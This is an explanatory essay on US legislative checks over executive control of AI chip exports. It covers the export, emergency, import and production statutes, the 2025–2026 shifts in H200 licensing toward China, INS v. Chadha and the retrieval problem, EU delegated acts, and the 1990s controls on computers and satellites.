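# Legislative checks on executive discretion over AI technology controls

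## The powers the executive holds over chips and AI

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", but Congress has passed statutes that let the president and the Commerce Department decide which advanced computer chips American companies may sell abroad. Under this arrangement, called delegation, the power still belongs to Congress, but the president or an agency uses it on the terms the statute sets. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, gives the usual reason for delegating. Export controls depend on detailed, fast-changing judgments about particular goods and buyers, and an agency can make those faster than a legislature can.

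The goods in question are mostly graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel. AI developers use them to train and run models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Chinese factories cannot yet produce as many advanced chips as Chinese AI companies want. A decision in Washington about a single product can therefore change how much computing power China's AI industry has.

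Four statutes supply most of the authority: one for exports, one for emergencies, one for imports and one for industrial production.

### Exports: ECRA and the license

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main legal basis for chip controls. Congress passed it as part of that year's defense bill and gave it no end date. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, decides which destinations and buyers need a license, and grants or refuses the licenses. The last power BIS cites in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is a catch-all that allows "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA", so long as no other law forbids it.

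Congress stated a policy in ECRA that controls should restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security. It did not require the president to make a formal finding before tightening or loosening the control on a chip. Most US agencies must publish a draft and take comments before a new rule takes effect, but BIS does not have to.

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The exporter applies to BIS, describing the item, the buyer and the intended use. BIS shares the application with the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which recommend approval, conditions or denial, and disagreements go to committees of more senior officials. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy, the standard that BIS sets by regulation for each kind of item and destination. Under a "presumption of denial,"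 officials deny the license unless the applicant can overcome a strong bias against the sale. Under "case-by-case review," they start without that bias. BIS can move a chip from one standard to the other by amending a few lines of regulation.

Much also depends on who is in charge. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, has insisted on personally examining nearly every application, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. Over the same period, the bureau lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the number of licenses processed fell about 25 percent as a result. Yet in November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who described pressure from Kessler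 to speed up clearance of those exports. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, a single appointee can delay applications across the board or speed up approval of a favored product.

Congress hears little of this as it happens. BIS sends Congress an annual report but does not have to notify it before granting most licenses. License records are confidential, though committees with jurisdiction can ask for them. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, after a request from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS published a summary of its China licensing data in 2024 and gave the committee additional unpublished data.

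### Emergencies, imports and production

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is broader than ECRA. It lets the president investigate, regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA), the president has to send the declaration to Congress, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress beforehand where possible, report on the actions taken, and update that report every six months.

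The president can renew a national emergency by issuing a notice, and some emergencies have lasted for decades. BIS listed emergency orders from 1994 and 2001, along with renewal notices from 2025, among the authorities for its January 2026 chip rule. President Biden used IEEPA in 2023 to order limits on American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. The Supreme Court held in 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs, but the president can still use it to block or regulate other foreign dealings.

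Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports, and it does require a finding first. The Commerce Department investigates whether imports of a product threaten to impair national security and reports to the president, who decides whether to agree and what to do. The president must then give Congress a written statement of reasons. Commerce sent its report on semiconductors to the White House on December 22, 2025, and on January 14, 2026 President Trump ordered a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips. According to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026), Commerce had not published the report when the duty took effect. The president also exempted a list of uses, among them US data centers and startups, and let Commerce exempt any other use it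 judges good for the domestic supply chain.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 reaches companies inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out its three working parts:

- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other orders. To control a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without serious disruption to civilian buyers.
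- **Title III** covers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. The president generally has to issue a determination first, and must notify the relevant committees of loans that pass $50 million in total, though the president can waive that notice in a national emergency.
- **Title VII** holds the definitions and several general powers, including a power to demand information from industry.

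The president has had little difficulty making the findings the Defense Production Act requires. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defense, and used Title III to expand them. Current law does not limit Title I to emergencies, but a bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 that month would confine its use to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

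Its end date sets this act apart. In December 2025, Congress extended most of its provisions from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The administration announced that October that it would use the act again, this time to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. The act has also been applied to AI. In October 2023, President Biden used it to order developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

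### Chip policy toward China, 2025–2026

The clearest example of the discretion these statutes allow is the second Trump administration's policy on chip exports, which changed several times in under two years. Congress did not vote on any of the changes, and the law did not require it to.

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits then in force for China. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Between those two decisions, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

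As a side effect, that announcement opened a gap that let Chinese companies' overseas units buy advanced chips for about a year. Nobody knows how many they bought, but Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. The Commerce Department closed the gap on Sunday, May 31, 2026, by posting guidance online.

The larger change concerned the H200, an Nvidia chip built for training and running large AI models in data centers and far more powerful than the H20. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy it. BIS wrote the decision into regulation five weeks later in the January 2026 rule, which took effect on the day of publication. The rule moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau.

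Under the limits BIS set, a chip qualifies if its "total processing performance", a measure of calculating speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic, is below 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H200, is too powerful to qualify. The Commerce Department has approved sales of Blackwell chips elsewhere, however. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announces approvals for one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000.

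An exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify that the sale will not cause delays for US customers and that the buyer screens its own customers, so that military users cannot reach the chips over the internet. The exporter must also name any remote users in China and seven other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. BIS may disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and every exporter using that laboratory then loses this easier form of review until they find another.

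The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS counts units in its explanation of the rule and computing power in the binding text, but the two measures are equivalent if the chip is identical in both markets. The counting period matters more, because US shipments are counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance grows with every American sale. Khawam estimates the allowance at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what observers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

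On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used a power in ECRA to publish the license data. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Reuters's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

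However, the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", a point that EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) emphasizes. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that limited numbers reached China in August under import licenses that Beijing was granting case by case.

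In November 2026 the administration tightened chip controls again. Chinese companies had been renting time on American chips in other countries' data centers, a practice the controls on shipping did not clearly cover. A new BIS rule, in force from November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling. BIS also began to require licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The rule took effect without waiting for public comments, which BIS will accept for 60 days.

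Two details of the November rule bear on the reach of ECRA. First, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The executive thus used regulation alone both to extend chip law to AI models and to withdraw that extension. Second, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

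### The argument over selling to China

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when it allowed H200 sales to China, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips would leave Washington with leverage and was better than pushing China to build its own. In his view, strict controls had backfired by giving market share to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and depriving American companies of revenue. Kessler said in a statement quoted by ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

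Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that no policy can be both permissive toward China and enforceable, and would ban all AI chip exports there. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security focus on the certifications, arguing that owners can redirect chips once they are inside China and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. The license data support at least their claim about the buyers. All four companies that the House committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though being on that list does not by itself bar a company from receiving a license.

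Beijing's behavior complicates Sacks's argument, because it is hard to make a country dependent on a product that its government is rationing. Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20, told technology companies to pause their H200 orders, and reportedly made buyers take domestic chips alongside imported ones. McGuire interprets this reluctance as a bargaining tactic by a country that badly needs the computing power. The small August deliveries are consistent with either interpretation.

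Critics of the chip sales have so far prevailed in Congress, at least in committee. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a chance to block such sales.

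## Why a simple majority cannot block the president

If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law, majorities in both chambers could vote to block a chip sale, but the president could veto their resolution. The sale would then go ahead unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto. For about fifty years, Congress avoided this obstacle by writing legislative vetoes into statutes. These clauses let one chamber, both chambers or a single committee cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. In a 1983 deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional.

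### The Chadha case

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who came from Kenya and held a British passport, entered the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. Immigration law allowed the attorney general to suspend the deportation of people who had lived in the country for seven years, had good moral character and would suffer "extreme hardship" if deported. An immigration judge decided in June 1974 that Chadha qualified. But the attorney general had to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could cancel it by resolution until the end of its next session.

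The House did so with three days to spare. According to the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution on December 12, 1975 against Chadha and five other people, out of 340 whose cases his committee had reviewed. The House passed it four days later without debate, a recorded vote or a printed copy for members to read. The Senate did not vote on it, and nobody sent it to the president. The immigration judge then ordered Chadha deported. When he appealed, the immigration service agreed with him that the veto clause was unconstitutional, which left the House and the Senate to defend it.

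Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the nine justices. He reasoned that the House's vote had changed the "legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside Congress, because it forced Chadha to leave after he had been allowed to stay. Without the veto clause, Congress could have done that only by passing a law. Under the Constitution's single procedure for making law, both chambers must pass the measure and then send it to the president to sign or veto, a step called presentment. The House resolution had skipped the Senate and the president, so it was void.

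A resolution of both chambers would have failed too, because it would still have skipped the president. James Madison warned the Constitutional Convention that Congress might avoid the veto by calling a bill a "resolution" or a "vote", and the delegates required such measures to go to the president whenever they need the agreement of both chambers. Burger added that where the framers wanted one chamber to act alone, they said so explicitly, as with the House's power to impeach and the Senate's powers to try impeachments, confirm appointees and approve treaties. He accepted that the legislative veto was convenient, but thought the framers had ranked other values above efficiency.

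Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but wanted a narrower ruling. In his view, the House had acted as a court by judging six named people without a hearing, and the justices did not need to rule on other legislative vetoes. Under that reasoning, a veto over a general policy, such as a rule on chip exports, might have survived.

Justice Byron White dissented, counting nearly 200 statutory provisions that the ruling would invalidate. He thought it left Congress with two bad options. It could either refuse to delegate and try to write laws detailed enough for every case, or delegate and lose control. Before the ruling, presidents had sent Congress 115 plans to reorganize federal agencies under statutes with legislative veto clauses, and Congress had rejected 23. Franklin Roosevelt had accepted legislative vetoes during the Second World War in exchange for exceptional powers.

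White argued that the clause in Chadha's case respected the Constitution's design. Chadha was deportable by law, and that could change only if the attorney general proposed to let him stay and neither chamber objected. The executive branch and both chambers therefore had to agree, as they would on a bill. White also found it odd that an agency could make binding rules without a vote in Congress, yet Congress could not reserve a check on those rules for itself.

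His point about agreement is strongest when a statute forbids something and the executive asks for an exception, because silence from both chambers can then count as consent. It is weaker for emergency powers, which the president uses first and reports to Congress afterwards.

### Why the power outlived its check

As a fallback, Congress's lawyers argued that if the veto clause was invalid, the attorney general's power to suspend deportations had to go as well, since Congress had granted that power on condition that it could veto suspensions. Burger rejected this, mainly because the immigration act contained a severability clause, a standard provision under which courts keep the rest of a statute if they strike down part of it.

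The Supreme Court also looked at why Congress had delegated the power to suspend deportations. Before 1940, a deportable immigrant who wanted to stay needed a private bill, a law passed for one person. A congressman complained in 1937 that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without finishing any. In 1948 Congress tried requiring both chambers to approve each suspension, and within a year a House committee called the system unworkable because it covered thousands of cases. The Court found too little evidence that Congress would have accepted that burden again if it had known it could not keep the legislative veto. Justice William Rehnquist disagreed, and thought Congress had never meant to delegate the power without the veto.

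As a result, the executive kept the authority and Congress lost its means of supervising its use. A drafter can try to prevent this with a non-severability clause, under which the power lapses if a court strikes down the check attached to it. Because Burger relied first on the words Congress had chosen, a court would have good reason to respect such a clause.

### From concurrent to joint resolutions

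The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) affected laws well beyond immigration. The National Emergencies Act (NEA), as enacted in 1976 (*Public Law 94-412*), allowed the two chambers to end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Arms Export Control Act (AECA), which governs foreign arms sales, had a similar clause. Justice White, dissenting, listed both among the provisions at risk.

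Congress amended the National Emergencies Act (NEA) and the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) to replace concurrent resolutions with joint resolutions, which the president can veto like any bill. A note in the U.S. Code dates the NEA change to August 16, 1985, and Congress amended the AECA in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019) concludes that the new procedure made it much harder for Congress to end an emergency.

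IEEPA's powers depend on an emergency declared under the NEA, so the 1985 amendment to the NEA controls how Congress can end both the emergency and the powers. But Congress did not update IEEPA's text. The House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures* still prints a section of IEEPA that refers to ending an emergency by concurrent resolution, a procedure the NEA no longer contains. Someone reading IEEPA alone could think Congress still has this power.

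The table shows how the change raised the number of votes Congress needs to block the president. It assumes that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, and that the vice president, who breaks ties in the Senate, sides with the president.

| Procedure | Votes that stop the president | Votes that protect the president |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by one chamber (void since 1983) | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators |
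| Concurrent resolution (void since 1983) | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Joint resolution that the president vetoes | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| Statute under which an action needs Congress's approval | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators |

A joint resolution needs only 218 representatives and 51 senators to pass, if the statute exempts it from the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold for ending debate. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president who wants to keep a chip policy therefore needs support from 146 representatives or 34 senators, about a third of one chamber. These numbers fall when members are absent, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting.

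The lawful way to give a simple majority its power back is to make an action lapse unless Congress passes a law approving it. Either chamber can then stop the action by voting no or by doing nothing. *Senate Report 118-316*, from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, recommended a bill that would require congressional approval of emergency declarations. The failure of the 1948 deportation system suggests that this method stops working when there are too many decisions to vote on. Congress could vote on a few large decisions a year, such as opening the Chinese market to a new class of chip, but BIS decides thousands of license applications.

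### The dispute over the retrieval problem

The gap between the votes needed to delegate a power and the votes needed to recover it is known as the retrieval problem. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which rejected tariffs under IEEPA, Justice Neil Gorsuch compared Congress with a person who hires an agent. An employer can withdraw authority from an agent who oversteps, but Congress first needs the president's signature, and any president who values the power has a strong reason to veto the bill. Once a court reads a doubtful statute as granting a power, Gorsuch wrote, it may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". He concluded that courts should require clear statutory language before finding that Congress delegated an extraordinary power.

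Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, replied that Congress can write narrow statutes from the start and cut back broad ones later. Either chamber alone can refuse to fund the government unless the president accepts limits, so in his view "Congress holds the cards". His three examples of Congress rescinding or restricting presidential power vary in strength. The Case-Church Amendment of 1973 cut off money for fighting in Indochina while President Nixon was still in office. President Carter supported the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, so Congress did not have to overcome his opposition. The Military Commissions Act of 2006 mostly gave President Bush what he had asked for after the Court ruled against his military trials.

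*Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, takes the problem seriously but treats it as a matter of degree. It ranks delegations by how hard Congress would find it to recover them:

- **Hardest:** powers given to the president, or to officials the president can fire, with nothing built in to help Congress. IEEPA is the essay's main example, since the president can veto a joint resolution that would end an emergency.
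- **Easier:** powers that expire by themselves, such as the import surcharge in the Trade Act of 1974, which lasts 150 days unless Congress extends it, and powers that the executive cannot use without new money. The essay also puts here powers given to agencies whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss, though it expected the Supreme Court to remove most of that protection.
- **No retrieval problem:** powers given to courts, states, private parties or Congress's own agencies, none of which can veto a bill.

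The powers over chip exports in the Export Control Reform Act are among the hardest for Congress to take back. The act gives them to the president and a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss, and it has no end date. Congress also can't easily use the budget to limit these powers, because approving a sale costs the government very little and cutting funds for the Bureau of Industry and Security would weaken enforcement along with licensing. Budget pressure works even less well on Section 232, the import statute, because its duties bring in revenue. The Defense Production Act is easier for Congress to control because most of it expires unless Congress renews it.

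The essay proposes that judges weigh the retrieval problem when they decide whether a delegation is constitutional. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) objects to considering that problem at all when interpreting statutes. It argues that judges would have to guess whether a future Congress could muster the votes, and that the meaning of a statute cannot depend on political odds. It also disputes the premise, citing cases in which Congress did take power back.

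### How often Congress has recovered a power

The strongest of these cases is the National Emergencies Act (NEA). In 1970 President Nixon paid for military action in Cambodia under the Feed and Forage Act, a Civil War-era law. The Senate responded by cataloging every emergency power that Congress had given presidents and never withdrawn. Investigators found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. President Truman, for instance, had used powers left over from the Depression to fight in Korea.

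The resulting act passed the House 388 to 5 and the Senate by voice vote, and President Ford signed it in September 1976. According to Dreeben and colleagues, it ended four emergencies and the powers that came with them under some 470 provisions of law. Congress regained a large amount of power, and no president since could easily have reversed that.

But Ford did not veto the bill, which responded to abuses by his predecessors. The next year Congress passed IEEPA, which again gave presidents broad economic powers. They have used it more than 70 times, by Kavanaugh's count. Congress had designed the concurrent resolution to keep emergencies short, but that tool lasted only until *Chadha*.

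Their more recent examples are weaker:

- **The Iraq war authorizations.** Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations in the defense bill for 2026, which passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20. President Trump signed it. Those were votes on the whole annual defense bill, and the wars in question had ended years before.
- **The COVID-19 emergency.** In 2023 the House voted 229 to 197 to end it, well short of two-thirds, and the Senate voted 68 to 23. President Biden could have vetoed the resolution with little fear of an override. He signed it a month before the date on which he had already said the emergency would end.
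- **The border wall emergency.** In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the override failed.

None of these four votes overcame a veto. In the one case where the president used his veto, he won.

Presidents have also given way when Congress attached a limit to money they needed. President Obama objected to restrictions on moving prisoners out of Guantanamo Bay, but in 2011 he signed the spending bill that contained them because he did not want the government's funding to lapse. That supports Kavanaugh's point about appropriations, though this approach requires a bill the president cannot do without.

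White's dissent mentions a veto override that Dreeben and colleagues leave out. Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution of 1973 over Nixon's veto to limit the president's use of troops without its consent. White described its key provision as a clause allowing Congress to end hostilities by concurrent resolution, but the reasoning in *Chadha* undercuts that clause too.

Congress can recover a power that the president no longer values, or values less than a spending bill, but it has rarely done so by ordinary legislation against a president determined to keep the power. Dreeben and colleagues are right that a president may yield to political pressure before any override vote, and they cite Justice Robert Jackson's view that opposition strong enough to pass a resolution would probably force a change of policy anyway. Whether a president yields depends heavily on his own stake in the policy.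 President Trump announced the H200 sales to China himself, so he is unlikely to give them up quietly.

Roosevelt's wartime bargain suggests that Congress is better placed to impose conditions when a president is asking for new authority, because the president needs its votes and will agree to them in return. Once the statute is in force, the president can keep the authority without accepting further conditions.

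### Committee approval after Chadha

Some legislative vetoes have continued in practice. Many spending laws bar an agency from doing something, typically moving money between programs, until particular committees approve. Presidents had regularly objected to committee vetoes even while they accepted vetoes by a whole chamber. These clauses were plainly invalid after *Chadha*, but Congress has since enacted hundreds more. Presidents often state when signing the bills that they will treat the clauses as requiring only notice to the committees, though agencies still ask for approval.

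An episode at NASA in 1984 shows why. The law capped spending on several of the agency's programs but let it exceed the caps if the appropriations committees agreed. President Reagan announced that his administration would ignore such approval clauses. The House committee answered that it would remove both the clause and NASA's permission to exceed the caps, so NASA would have needed a new law each time it wanted to go over one. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees proposing to drop the clause from the statute and promising not to exceed the caps without their approval.

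An agency's informal promise to a committee does not change anyone's legal rights, so a court has nothing to strike down. The promise holds because the agency needs money and goodwill from the same committees every year. This gives the committee real influence over an agency that wants flexibility, but much less over a decision the White House has made and wants to carry out. An administration can also drop the custom if it is willing to anger the committee.

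### The right of objection in the European Union

The European Union allows the kind of legislative veto that *Chadha* forbids. EU lawmakers, the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers, often let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fill in or amend the less essential parts of a law by "delegated act". Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them reserve the right for either body to revoke the delegation or to object to a particular act before it takes effect. The Commission cannot veto an objection.

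The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses of AI and change the threshold of computing power above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

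Objecting is still hard. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. In 2022, 278 members of Parliament voted to block rules that classed some gas and nuclear projects as green investments, short of the 353 then needed, and the rules went through. But in 2016 Parliament voted 602 to 4 to block rules on the fact sheets that sellers of investment products must give small investors, and the Commission had to revise the rules.

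The EU treaty lets a single chamber cancel an executive decision, but the United States would need a constitutional amendment to allow this. Burger found that the Constitution lets one chamber act alone in only four cases, which cover impeachments, appointments and treaties. An ordinary statute could still copy the AI Act's waiting period and fixed term, and Congress could write a stricter version in which the power ends unless both chambers vote to renew it.

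## Setting the limits in the statute itself

If a statute itself says which goods need which kind of license, Congress does not have to take that power back from the president. A president who wants looser rules must persuade both chambers to pass a new law. If ECRA had set a presumption of denial for chips in the H200's class, BIS could not have moved them to case-by-case review in January 2026 by amending its own regulation.

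The drawback of writing a rule into a statute is that Congress has to update it as technology changes. Congress can instead let the agency set the rule and use the statute to limit how the agency may change it. It took this lighter approach with high-performance computers in 1997 and the stricter one, writing the rule into law, with commercial satellites in 1998, but neither worked as it had hoped.

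### Computers: a limit the president could raise

During the 1990s the Commerce Department measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a license to export machines above a set level. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers according to the risk they posed. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to civilian buyers there needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS, and exports to military buyers needed one above 2,000. The administration relied on a Stanford University study's finding that exports of such machines could not be controlled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence for that claim.

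American computers soon turned up in places that should not have had them. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes 16 IBM computers at the Russian laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, and a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute. Congress responded by adding new controls to the defense bill for fiscal 1998. President Clinton signed it in November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats, according to *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (Arms Control Association, 1997).

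The procedure still appears as a note in the U.S. Code. An exporter who wants to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country notifies Commerce, which has 24 hours to tell the Defense, Energy and State Departments. Those departments have 10 days to object in writing, and the exporter needs a license only if one of them does. Commerce must also inspect every such computer after delivery, report the results to Congress each year and explain any inspection it missed.

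Congress let the president raise the 2,000 figure after sending four committees a report on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers could have, and how those uses would affect US security. The new figure would take effect six months after the report. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

However, the figure in the statute determined only which sales required notice. The president could still immediately raise the separate level above which every sale needed a license. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that in August 2000 Clinton raised the license level to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, while the notice level stayed at 12,500 until the following February.

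The table combines figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson with GAO's. The levels from 1996 on apply to civilian buyers in tier 3, and those from August 2000 on also apply to military buyers.

| Date of the change | License needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
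| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Presidents raised the license level five times in the two and a half years after July 1999, to 27 times what it had been when Congress acted. Congress did not resist these increases; it shortened the waiting period, and in 1999 it let the level for inspections rise along with the level for notice.

A fixed limit would have been worse. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the limit Congress had written into the law in 1997. If that limit had stayed in force, Commerce would have had to review the sale of an ordinary office computer to a Chinese company and then send someone to inspect it.

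Buyers could also get around the limit by linking smaller machines into a cluster. By early 2000, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the license level set that August. GAO called the control system ineffective for this reason. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that clustering had made powerful computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis from the previous October had found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine.

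By 2000, government experts and companies agreed that the statute's unit, MTOPS, no longer measured computer performance properly. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in July 2002 that Congress would have to change the law to replace it. But by June 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the executive branch was using a new unit, the weighted teraflop. The U.S. Code lists no changes to the section after October 2000, so the executive branch seems to have switched units without an amendment.

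### Weak justifications and missed inspections

GAO reviewed the president's reports and found in November 1999 that the first one did not fully meet the law's requirements. It reached similar conclusions about later ones in 2000, 2001, 2002 and 2006. In testimony in 2000, GAO said it could not assess one increase because the administration had justified it with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no law or regulation defined.

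GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) shows how little work went into the largest increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to check it with a formal study.

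The report hardly addressed the other two subjects. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the level on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's needs. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers.

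None of this stopped the increase, which took effect in March 2002. The law specified what the president's report had to contain but set no penalty for omissions, and the waiting period ran whether the report was good or bad.

The inspections went little better. Exporters shipped 390 computers that required inspection in fiscal 1998, and Commerce had inspected 104, or 27 percent, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. All 104 results were favorable. By January 2002 more than 700 inspections were outstanding, because Commerce could carry out the inspections Congress required only when the Chinese government let American officials visit. A Commerce official said the backlog included computers no longer powerful enough to need controls, but he also testified that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced machines with potential military uses.

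Clinton recommended in January 2001 that his successor seek repeal of the law. In May 2003 the House voted down a repeal, 217 to 207. The president therefore still had to report increases, and in 2017 President Trump delegated that duty to the secretary of commerce.

### Satellites: a rule only Congress could change

The State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover everything on the Munitions List. For most of the period after 1976, the department treated commercial satellites as weapons. The Clinton administration moved them to the Commerce Department's more flexible licensing system in 1996.

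That year a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral failed. An insurance broker demanded a report on the cause before it would cover more launches, according to Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020). Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, took part in the inquiry without any US official present. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice had improved Chinese missiles, and some blamed the looser controls. However, the incident happened before Commerce took over, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. Loral later paid $20 million to settle its case, and Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

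In *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999*, Congress ordered that all satellites and related items on Commerce's list move to the Munitions List on March 15, 1999. The transfer applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and had no performance threshold, end date or waiver. It also brought satellites back under the US arms embargo on China.

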